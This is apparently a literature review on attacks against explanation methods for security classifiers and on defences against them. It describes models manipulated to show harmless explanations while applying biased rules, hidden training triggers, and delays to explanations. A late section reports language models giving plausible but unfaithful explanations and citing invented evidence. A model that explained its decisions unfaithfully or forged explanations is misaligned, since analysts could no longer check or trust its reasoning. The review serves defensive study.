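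Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, studied security data. They attacked three types of classifier on four datasets of phishing addresses and network traffic, and measured how the SHAP values changed. Their Explainability Stability Index (ESI) is

$$\text{ESI} = 1 - \frac{1}{\varepsilon_{\max}} \int_0^{\varepsilon_{\max}} \frac{\bar{D}(\varepsilon)}{\bar{D}(\varepsilon_{\max})}\, d\varepsilon$$

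where $\bar{D}(\varepsilon)$ is the average change in the SHAP values when the attack may move each feature by up to $\varepsilon$. The largest $\varepsilon$ was 0.3 standard deviations. An index of 0.5 fits a steady drift, and an index near 0 means that the explanations changed about as much under the weakest attack as under the strongest.

The ZOO attack estimates how the classifier's output changes when each feature changes slightly. This fails against XGBoost, a classifier built from many decision trees, because its output stays constant until a feature crosses a threshold, so ZOO's alterations are little more than random noise. On the phishing data, XGBoost's accuracy averaged 0.980 under this attack and 0.981 without it. Its explanations were much less stable, with an ESI of about 0.06 to 0.16.

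When the ESI is calculated from only a few values of $\varepsilon$, it cannot fall below a certain minimum. If the calculation used the study's ten values, that minimum would be 0.056, the score for an explanation that changed completely at the first step. The lowest XGBoost result would then be close to the minimum.

However, the index doesn't measure how large the change was. Doubling every change in the SHAP values would leave it the same, so the ESI can be low even when the explanations changed only slightly. Rajhans and Khawarev acknowledge this limit, and their results come from single runs. Still, the experiment shows that testing predictions alone is not enough. It also shows that the choice of attack matters, because another attack, Square Attack, lowered XGBoost's average accuracy on the same data to 0.362.

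### Manipulated models

In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) exploited the altered copies of an input that black-box methods use to explain a decision. Many of these copies look nothing like real inputs, so a manipulated model can learn to recognise them. It applies a biased rule to real inputs and a harmless rule to the unrealistic copies. LIME and SHAP fit their explanations to the model's answers on the copies, so they describe the harmless rule. Warnecke and colleagues consider LEMNA open to the same attack because it also depends on the labels of altered copies.

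This attack makes the explanations of ordinary inputs false, possibly all of them, rather than exploiting a rare input. None of these explanations needs to be empty. The attack requires control over how the system classifies the copies, which an outside malware author normally lacks but a dishonest supplier or an employee could have. Slack and colleagues tested it on data about criminal records, credit and crime rates, not on security data.

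An attacker who can alter only the training data is in a weaker position. Noppel and Wressnegger describe poisoning aimed at explanations as an open research question. One known option is to surround each target with poisoned examples, but this requires substantial resources even for a few targets.

Building the explanation into the classifier avoids the need for the unrealistic copies. *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications* (Shreekumar, Syu and colleagues, 2026) presents XSEC, a classifier that compares groups of features with learned patterns, called prototypes, and computes both the label and the explanation from the similarity scores. The groups are fixed after training, so an attacker who alters only the input can change how much each group counts but can't add a feature to the explanation from outside the predicted class's groups.

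*Birds look like cars* (2025) shows that someone who controls training can plant a hidden trigger in image classifiers with built-in explanations. The trigger changes the prediction, while the explanation can either stay the same or point somewhere irrelevant. XSEC also relies on prototypes, so it may share this weakness.

### The 2025 experiment on intrusion detectors

Arreche and Abdallah adapted the attack by Slack and colleagues to network traffic and white-box methods. They trained a biased model that relies on a single feature, such as flow duration for denial-of-service attacks, and an adversarial model that includes an unrelated feature with random values. For 100 samples per dataset, they recorded how often each feature appeared among the top three. With the biased model alone, the biased feature always ranked first. The table shows where that feature ranked under the adversarial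 model.

| Method | CICIDS-2017 | RoEduNet-SIMARGL2021 | NSL-KDD |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLift | Second and third place, about 30% | Third place, almost always | Rarely |
| Integrated Gradients | First and second place, about 40% | Second place, about 60% | Less often than on the other datasets |
| LRP | All three places, most often third | Less often than on CICIDS-2017 | Under 10% in any place |

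They conclude that Integrated Gradients is the most robust of the three, and that white-box methods generally resist the attack better than SHAP and LIME did in the group's 2024 study. The only exception was LIME on NSL-KDD, which performed about as well as the white-box methods.

The evidence for ranking the white-box methods is weak, because with 100 samples a gap of ten percentage points could easily be chance. The scoring is also ambiguous. If the model really decides by the biased feature, a faithful explanation should rank that feature first. DeepLift's result on RoEduNet-SIMARGL2021 puts it third, which would understate its influence, yet the study treats this result as its best because the unrelated feature rarely appears. On NSL-KDD, the methods often listed neither feature, which counts as resistance to the random values but doesn't expose the bias.

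It is also unclear why the attack should work on LRP at all. The original version depends on unrealistic copies, and LRP makes none. One possibility is that the adversarial network learned to use the random feature. An explanation that lists this feature would then be faithful, and the test would count it as compromised. (Integrated Gradients is a different case, because the points along its path from the baseline can be as unrealistic as LIME's copies.)

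The experiment assumes that the attacker has already broken into the system and replaced the model, which is the hardest part of the attack. Arreche and Abdallah don't explain how someone would do this, and they say only that an attacker could "in theory" run a denial-of-service attack behind a convincing explanation. Noppel and Wressnegger note that an attacker with this much control can keep the original model for the predictions and forge only the explanations, which is simpler. Every prediction then stays correct, and the quality of the explanation method no longer matters.

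### Late explanations

A correct explanation is of little use if it arrives after the attack is over. LEMNA needed an hour to explain DAMD's largest app, so 24 such apps would occupy one machine for a whole day. Warnecke and colleagues measured this on an app from a research collection, so the result shows how long a large input can take but not how an attack would go in practice. The attack would also depend on someone requesting the explanations, so the attacker would usually have to submit files that the detector flags.

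The choice of method affects explanation time far more than the attacker's effort does. On average, explaining one of DAMD's apps took 690 seconds with LEMNA, 0.74 seconds with LIME and 0.013 seconds with LRP. A time limit would stop LEMNA from blocking the queue, but any app that exceeded the limit would get no explanation. With a ten-minute limit, that would include an app that takes LEMNA's average time.

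An attacker can also delay explanations by sending many small inputs. In Arreche and Abdallah's timings on CICIDS-2017, DeepLift took 8.5 seconds to explain 500 flows but 1,324 seconds to explain 10,000. Twenty separate batches of 500 should take only about 170 seconds, so much of the delay comes from how the software handles large batches.

XSEC avoids a separate explanation step, and Shreekumar and colleagues report that it cut explanation time by a factor of 3 to 10 on average. They warn that slow explanations can delay the response to an attack but don't measure how much damage such a delay causes.

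### Obstacles outside the laboratory

Most of these attacks come from image research, where an attacker can change thousands of pixels slightly. Security data are less flexible. In Drebin+, for example, the smallest possible change to a feature is from 0 to 1. A changed program must still run. Warnecke and colleagues expect that applying the existing attacks directly to VulDeePecker or DAMD would produce broken code or invalid behaviour. They think the attacks could be adapted with more research.

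The same problem affects the 2026 results on phishing data. Many features in that data have only two or three possible values, but the attacks shift them by a fraction of a standard deviation, so the altered inputs may not match any web address that could exist. Rajhans and Khawarev cite earlier criticism that security research has borrowed unrealistic assumptions about attackers from computer vision.

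In one respect, though, an attacker has more freedom with a malicious app than with an image. An altered photograph has to look unchanged to a person, but an app can change a lot as long as it still works, because only its author has seen the earlier version.

Keeping the model secret protects it only partly. Warnecke and colleagues trained substitute networks on the outputs of Drebin+ and Mimicus+, assuming unlimited queries, and explained both the substitutes and the originals with LRP. On average, the substitute and the original shared about 70% of their top ten features for Drebin+ and about 55% for Mimicus+. Warnecke and colleagues propose substitutes as a way for defenders to use white-box methods without access to the model. An attacker could presumably use a substitute to prepare an input too, but it might not work on the original because the explanations differ. Noppel and Wressnegger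 write that attacks on one explanation method generally don't work on another unless the methods are closely related or the attacker designs the attack to transfer.

None of these studies documents an attack on explanations outside the laboratory. *Autonomous Cyber Resilience via a Co-Evolutionary Arms Race* (2025) describes, only as a future development, an attacking program that would evade a detector and make the SHAP plot point to a single noisy sensor as the cause. The lack of known cases is weak evidence of safety, because an analyst who believes a false explanation would not report an attack.

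### Does better coverage make a method more robust?

Arreche and Abdallah claim that a complete explanation method is automatically more resilient because it can determine whether an explanation is valid. That ability doesn't follow from their definition of completeness, since a method could explain every input correctly and still give the analyst no way to check any of the explanations.

Whether the claim is true depends on what "complete" means. If it just means that the method never returns a degenerate explanation, completeness protects only against empty explanations. Dombrowski and colleagues' attack produces a detailed explanation, so it can succeed against a method that never returns an empty one. Warnecke and colleagues rate Gradients, Integrated Gradients and LRP as complete but give all three their lowest rating for robustness.

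If "complete" means that the method explains every input correctly, the claim is stronger. Altered inputs must then get correct explanations too, so an attacker who can change only the input can't produce a false one. The explanation can still change sharply between nearly identical inputs if the reasons for the classifier's output change, as in the example with the larger of two features. An attacker who controls the display can show a false explanation whatever the method's properties.

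The axiom that attributions must add up to the difference between two outputs, also called completeness in some papers, helps with robustness. According to Noppel and Wressnegger, many recent proofs that an explanation can't change much rely on it. They also observe that an attacker may be unable to produce some explanations, such as one that gives every feature zero. The axiom can rule out that explanation, but not a misleading one, because it doesn't determine which features get the credit.

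The measurements also don't show that coverage produces robustness, or the reverse. In the 2025 intrusion study, Integrated Gradients ranked first for robustness, while LRP and DeepLift ranked first for completeness. On CICIDS-2017, where Integrated Gradients had its best robustness result, it passed the class-change test for none of the botnet flows. Both tests have serious flaws, so the results can't show that coverage and robustness are unrelated.

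*Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in IoT Intrusion Detection Systems* found a similar split. SHAP scored higher on completeness, while LIME's top features changed less under the DeepFool attack. But once DeepFool has changed the prediction, there is a different prediction to explain. LIME's top features may have changed less partly because LIME doesn't respond to what the classifier does, which would fit the study's finding that LIME gives more weight to spurious features.

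An explanation method can even be perfectly robust and explain nothing. Many neural networks have regions where the output is a linear function of the input, and Noppel and Wressnegger describe how to guarantee that a Gradients explanation stays constant inside such a region. For the toy classifier that needs only one of two features, the constant explanation around an app with both is (0, 0), which assigns no relevance to either feature.

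An explanation method that gives similar inputs similar explanations can also help an attacker who wants to change a prediction but keep the old explanation. Requiring the explanation to change noticeably whenever the label changes helps an attacker who wants to alter both. Noppel and Wressnegger conclude that the properties a defender needs against one attacker can conflict with those needed against another.

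## What can be done about inputs that a method explains badly or not at all?

No common explanation method is valid for every input, but a security team can often detect that a method has failed before an analyst relies on the result. The team can also modify the method or use another one.

### Checking an explanation before showing it

The check that needs the least computation reuses the labels that LIME, SHAP and LEMNA have already collected for altered copies of the input. A program calculates the share of copies that changed class and withholds the explanation if that share is below a floor, such as the 5% that Warnecke and colleagues used. On Drebin+, this rule would withhold most explanations of benign apps but few of malicious ones.

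Setting a threshold for agreement between runs is harder, because black-box explanations overlap so little that a strict one would withhold almost all of them. It seems better to run the method three times and show only the features that make the top ten every time. Three random top-ten lists from Mimicus+'s 135 features would share about 0.05 features on average, so a feature that recurs is unlikely to be there by chance, though it can still be the wrong feature.

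Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Cannot Explain*, train a second model to decide when to withhold. Their system, REX, gives each explanation a quality score $\phi$ and compares it with a threshold $\tau$:

$$m(x) = \begin{cases} \text{reject} & \text{if } \phi(x, f, e) < \tau \\ \bigl(f(x),\, e(f, x)\bigr) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $f$ is the classifier and $e$ is the explanation method. REX learns $\phi$ from attributions, measurements of their faithfulness and stability, and labels that mark each explanation as good or bad. On five non-security datasets, its area under the ROC curve ranged from 0.67 to 0.99, where random guessing scores 0.5.

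REX beat two simpler rules, a novelty rule that rejects inputs unlike the training data and a confidence rule that rejects inputs the classifier is unsure about. On sleep recordings, REX scored 0.77, the novelty rule 0.54 and the confidence rule 0.24. A score that far below 0.5 means that confident predictions tended to have worse explanations. Reversing the confidence rule would have given 0.76, nearly the same as REX. A novelty check is still useful for judging the label, but it can't replace a check of the explanation.

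REX's lead comes partly from receiving the faithfulness and stability values as inputs, which the simpler rules did not. Those same values helped determine which explanations the tests counted as bad. An explanation was bad if it was among the 10% least faithful or least stable, or if it failed a simulated human judgment.

REX also withholds the prediction and passes the case to a person. That would be risky in a malware detector, because an attacker who can build a file that the method explains badly could then stop the detector from reporting a prediction. A detector should keep the alert and withhold only the explanation.

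### One app, from check to decision

The Android app for which SHAP returned only zeros shows how the checks work together. Suppose an analyst is already investigating the phone the app came from, the detector labels the app "benign", and all 500 altered copies keep that label.

1. The share of copies that changed class is 0%, so the explanation fails the first check.
2. A constant function reproduces all 500 labels without error, so a check of the local model's fit passes.
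3. Every run returns the same zeros, normally in the same order, so the agreement between runs is perfect and that check passes too.

Even an explanation that contains no information passes two of the three checks, so the program should withhold any explanation that fails any of them. The analyst then sees the verdict "benign" and a note that the classifier also labeled every altered copy of the input benign.

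The analyst can try another method, such as Gradients. But Warnecke and colleagues found that the three features Gradients ranks highest for this app (the touchscreen, the launcher category and the internet permission) are common in both benign and malicious apps, and they consider the combination an artifact of the dataset. The Gradients explanation may well be faithful to the model, but it gives the analyst no reason to believe the app is harmless. The sensible decision is to leave the case open, run the app in an isolated environment and report the artifact to the model's designer.

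Warnecke and colleagues call this app benign in their text, but in the caption above the two explanations they identify it as FakeInstaller, malware that secretly sends text messages to premium numbers. If the caption is right, the detector missed an attack, and an analyst who accepted the touchscreen as a reason would have missed it too.

### Changing how the copies are made

Since LIME's copies only lose features, the obvious remedy is to switch absent features on as well. Suppose a detector has 5,000 features and labels an app malicious if it has any of 20 suspicious ones. If each absent feature is switched on with probability $q$, the share of copies labelled malicious is

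$$1 - (1 - q)^{20}$$

A 5% share requires a $q$ of about 0.26%, a modest change that adds roughly 13 features to each copy. But if the detector reacts only to one particular pair of features, the share is $q^2$, so a 5% share requires a $q$ of 22%. Each copy then gains about 1,100 features and no longer resembles an app. Copying several features at once from a real malicious app would keep such pairs together.

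Drawing replacement values from real data doesn't help if the method changes one feature at a time, as Quantitative Input Influence does. Its designers proposed a version that changes sets of features, but Warnecke and colleagues write that this doesn't solve the problem either.

A more careful sampler draws values that are realistic given the other features, so that a flow's mean packet length never exceeds its maximum packet length. This avoids impossible traffic but can give credit to a feature that the classifier ignores. Suppose two binary features are always equal, each is 1 with probability 0.5, and the classifier's output is the first feature, $f(x) = x_1$. For the input (1, 1), Shapley values with independent sampling give the features 0.5 and 0. With realistic sampling, knowing either feature reveals the other, so each gets 0.25. An analyst would learn that both features predict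 the output, but not which one the classifier uses.

Direct tests on security data are scarce. When El-Mahmoud and colleagues made LIME's altered copies of an input obey the rules of network traffic, repeated runs agreed less with each other in half of their settings. In *Agree to Disagree*, Dietz, Hajizadeh and colleagues (2024) describe a study by Tritscher, Wolf and colleagues in which SHAP could explain three intrusion detectors well, but the quality of the explanations depended heavily on the baseline, and the best baseline differed between detectors.

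Realistic sampling also works worst on rare and anomalous inputs, where it is most needed. The sampler has to learn from data which feature values occur together, and the cleaned CICIDS-2017 has only 36 infiltration flows. For an anomalous input, the data may contain no similar example.

### Explaining the network or a copy of it

Warnecke and colleagues recommend Integrated Gradients and LRP wherever the network is accessible, since neither depends on randomly altered copies of the input. This removes one cause of empty explanations but leaves others, such as an input that equals the baseline. The advice is also not settled. According to Dietz and colleagues, an earlier comparison by Tritscher, Ring and colleagues on synthetic and intrusion data found that perturbation methods outperformed gradient-based ones.

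If a team can't access the network itself, it can train a copy on the network's outputs and explain the copy. Warnecke and colleagues consider this better than using a black-box method. They trained three copies each of Drebin+ and Mimicus+, with one, two and three hidden layers. However, the copies shared only about 70% of their top ten features with the original for Drebin+, and 55% for Mimicus+. This overlap measures how closely a copy's explanation matches LRP's explanation of the original, which may itself be wrong.

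Explanations from the Drebin+ copies matched one another more closely (about 0.85) than they matched the original's. A team without access to the original could train several copies, see that their explanations match, and wrongly conclude that they also match the original's.

Even a copy that gives the same output as the original for every possible app can have different attributions. For example, if two features can only be 0 or 1, the original $f(x) = x_1 x_2$ and the copy $\tilde{f}(x) = x_1^2 x_2$ agree on all four possible apps. But for an app with both features and a baseline of zeros, Integrated Gradients gives (1/2, 1/2) for the original and (2/3, 1/3) for the copy. The attributions differ because Integrated Gradients uses gradients at values between 0 and 1. No real app has these values, so querying the original with real apps can't reveal the difference.

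A copy is least reliable for rare inputs, because it learns from the queries it receives. Noppel and Wressnegger define the agreement rate of two classifiers as the share of inputs on which they predict the same class:

$$\text{fid}_P(F, \tilde{F}) = \Pr_{x \sim P}\bigl(F(x) = \tilde{F}(x)\bigr)$$

If $P$ is ordinary traffic, the rate can be high despite errors on rare attacks, as it can for a surrogate tree. In a local version of the rate, $P$ contains only inputs close to the one being explained. A team that wants to explain a rare flow should measure the local rate and, if that rate is low, send more queries near the flow.

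### Proving which features are enough

Abductive explanations, also called formal explanations, name a set $S$ of features that guarantees the decision. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, state the guarantee for a region $\Omega(x)$ around the input, often all inputs whose features differ from $x$ by at most some $\varepsilon$:

$$\text{for every } x' \in \Omega(x): \quad x'_i = x_i \text{ for all } i \in S \;\Rightarrow\; F(x') = F(x)$$

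A formal explanation can account for an app on which both LIME and Integrated Gradients fail. If a classifier needs two features for the label "malicious" and the app has only the first, the formal explanation is the absence of the second, which guarantees the label "benign". The proof doesn't depend on how common such apps are in the training data.

The usual algorithm starts with all features fixed and tries to free them one at a time. After each attempt, a verifier program checks whether the guarantee still holds. The algorithm can't test each feature separately and then free all that pass, because if either of two features is enough for the label, it can free either one but not both.

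Each check takes a lot of computing time. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) notes that it is NP-complete for a neural network, so the time can grow exponentially with the network's size. The paper's method merges similar neurons into a smaller network whose output range always contains the original's output, so a proof for the smaller network also holds for the original. A copy trained in the ordinary way doesn't have this guarantee, so a proof about it may not hold for the original.

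Boumazouza and colleagues instead compute upper and lower bounds on the network's output, which lets them free many features at once. They report the first formal explanations of this kind for a ResNet, a deep image network, on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, where exact methods are impractical. Drebin+ is a much smaller network, but it has thousands of features, so freeing them one by one takes thousands of checks.

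Another option is to restrict the classifier. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) deals with networks that compute a separate score for each feature and add the scores up. According to *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026), the number of checks needed to find the smallest explanation for such a model grows only linearly with the number of features. For general networks, finding the smallest explanation is thought to be even harder than an NP-complete problem. But additive models can't represent some patterns, such as an alert whenever the numbers of requests and replies differ.

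A proven explanation can still be useless to an analyst. The set of all features always satisfies the guarantee, so a formal method can return an explanation for every input, but that explanation may be a list of all 78 flow statistics. Boumazouza and colleagues point out that this happens when the bounds are too loose to prove that any feature can be left out. At the other extreme, if no change within $\Omega(x)$ affects the class, the empty set is a correct explanation.

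Some explanations are long even with a perfect verifier. For the detector with 20 suspicious features, a proof that an app is benign has to list all 20 as absent, and with 1,000 features it would have to list all 1,000.

An input can also have many short proofs. Suppose a classifier predicts "attack" if at least five of ten features are present, and a flow has all ten. Any five of them guarantee the label, so there are 252 correct explanations of the same size. An analyst who sees only one could easily assume that the other five features don't matter.

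### Asking several methods

Explanation methods can disagree about the same input, so running several and trusting what they agree on may not always help. Dietz and colleagues tested for agreement among six methods, using five classifiers and three intrusion datasets. They trained the classifiers on ten features per dataset and compared the explanations of 1,000 random test samples. All the classifiers had a macro F1 above 0.96, so the disagreements are unlikely to come from poor classifiers.

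For one flow, 11 of the 18 combinations of method and classifier ranked the SYN flag, which marks the start of a connection, as the strongest evidence for the prediction. Agreement was weaker overall. Most pairs of explanations shared at least as many of their top five features as two random lists drawn from ten features would on average, which is 2.5. But many pairs agreed on the top feature no more often than chance. On one dataset, gradient-based and perturbation methods agreed less often than random signs would on whether a feature counted for or against the label.

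Correlated features may explain part of the disagreement between methods. On CICIDS-2017, some methods ranked the mean packet size first and others the maximum, and both can be reasonable answers. In *I Choose You*, Dietz, Schleicher and colleagues (2025) therefore tested whether removing features before training makes SHAP and LIME agree more. It did on artificial data with duplicated features, but on real intrusion data the gains were modest and agreement sometimes fell. The selection method that raised agreement most for a neural network on CICIDS-2017 also lowered the network's F1 by roughly 5%.

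In one of the artificial tests, the two methods agreed most on the order of the features when the features were chosen at random, but accuracy was poor. Dietz and colleagues suspect that only one useful feature was left, so both methods ranked it first. High agreement can therefore be a sign of a bad classifier.

Subasi and colleagues tested agreement another way, called cross-explanation. They took the top features of one classifier, trained a different type of classifier on only those features, and measured how well the second classifier performed. Different explanation methods usually identified different features as important. Even if the second classifier performed well, that would show only that the features are informative, not that the first classifier used them.

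Methods can also agree because they share a weakness. For the app that has only one of two necessary features, a majority vote of LIME, Integrated Gradients and Gradients would result in the empty explanation. Disagreement doesn't prove an error either, since two of the 252 proofs above can have no feature in common. Disagreement is still a useful warning if one compares the overlap with chance. Two random top-ten lists drawn from 78 features share 1.3 features on average, so an overlap of two means little.

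### Explanations written by language models

A language model appears to explain every input because it almost always returns text, but the text may have little to do with the classifier's decision. In *eX-NIDS*, for example, explanations cited feature values that the model had never received.

*Large Language Models as Explainable Cyberattack Detectors for Energy Industrial Control Systems* (2026) rules out invented evidence by making the model copy each item word for word from the input. All the cited evidence passed this check, but removing it changed only 73.15% of the decisions. The explanations for the other 27% aren't necessarily unfaithful, because the input may have contained other evidence that was sufficient for the same decision.

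The change in the model's score is more worrying. The score fell by 0.162 on average, with quartiles of about 0.13, 0.25 and 0.38. If these figures describe the same decisions, the average can be that low only if the score rose by at least 0.11 on average in the bottom quarter. Where the score rose, the cited evidence had counted against the decision it was supposed to support. The language model was also less accurate (98.2%) than logistic regression (99.7%), a much simpler model whose weights a person can read.

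*Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) reports high marks for explanations, from 3.79 to 4.64 out of 5 on four tasks. A language model graded each explanation against a description of the real attack, and two of the researchers rated 30 examples by hand as a check. The marks measure whether an explanation is right about the attack, not whether it reflects how the model being tested reached its verdict. The test covers only attacks that the models detected, leaving out missed attacks and false alarms.

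*Walk the Talk?* (2025) measures faithfulness more directly, by checking whether a model's explanation mentions the concepts that most affect its answer. It found plausible but unfaithful explanations in tests of three language models on two sets of questions from outside security, and warns that these can make users overconfident. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) takes the more favourable view that a model's explanations of itself help to predict its behaviour. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing faithfulness tests don't suit these self-explanations, partly because the output varies, so a single run proves little.

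*MARS* (2026) calculates its score from the explanation. A language model generates claims about possible malware, each with a category and a severity, and a fixed formula outside the model converts them into the score. An analyst can repeat the calculation and see exactly how each claim affected the score. The claims can still be wrong, and they can change from one run to the next.

Language models can also translate attributions into plain language, which the survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) considers a natural bridge to analysts. But this could hide failures that analysts would otherwise notice, such as a row of zero attributions, by turning them into a fluent paragraph about normal behaviour. The checks therefore have to come before the translation.

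### Do analysts make better decisions?

Whether any of these remedies helps in practice depends on the analyst, and there is little evidence about this. Nadeem and colleagues found user studies in only 14% of cases, with a median of 8 participants. If all 8 participants in a study found an explanation helpful, up to 31% of all analysts could still disagree, at 95% confidence. Analysts also need time to learn to use explanations. Nadeem and colleagues cite a simple tool that plots reconstruction errors and lists the main anomalies, and analysts could need a full day to get used to it.

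Researchers often judge their own tools instead. The evaluation in *PROVEX* relies on feedback from peers and the researchers' own analysis of one attack scenario. In that scenario, the explanation highlights that a web server started a command shell, an event never observed before. The researchers expect an analyst to immediately recognize this as the warning sign, which is plausible, but they didn't measure whether analysts do.

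*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) reports a controlled study with security practitioners that compared written reasons, confidence displays, counterfactuals and combinations of these. The style of explanation significantly affected how accurately participants decided, how well their trust matched the system's reliability, and how much mental effort they needed. A comparison of styles can't show whether analysts do better with no explanation than with a bad one. Testing that would require giving two groups inputs that the method explains badly, showing the explanations to only one group, and comparing the groups' decisions.
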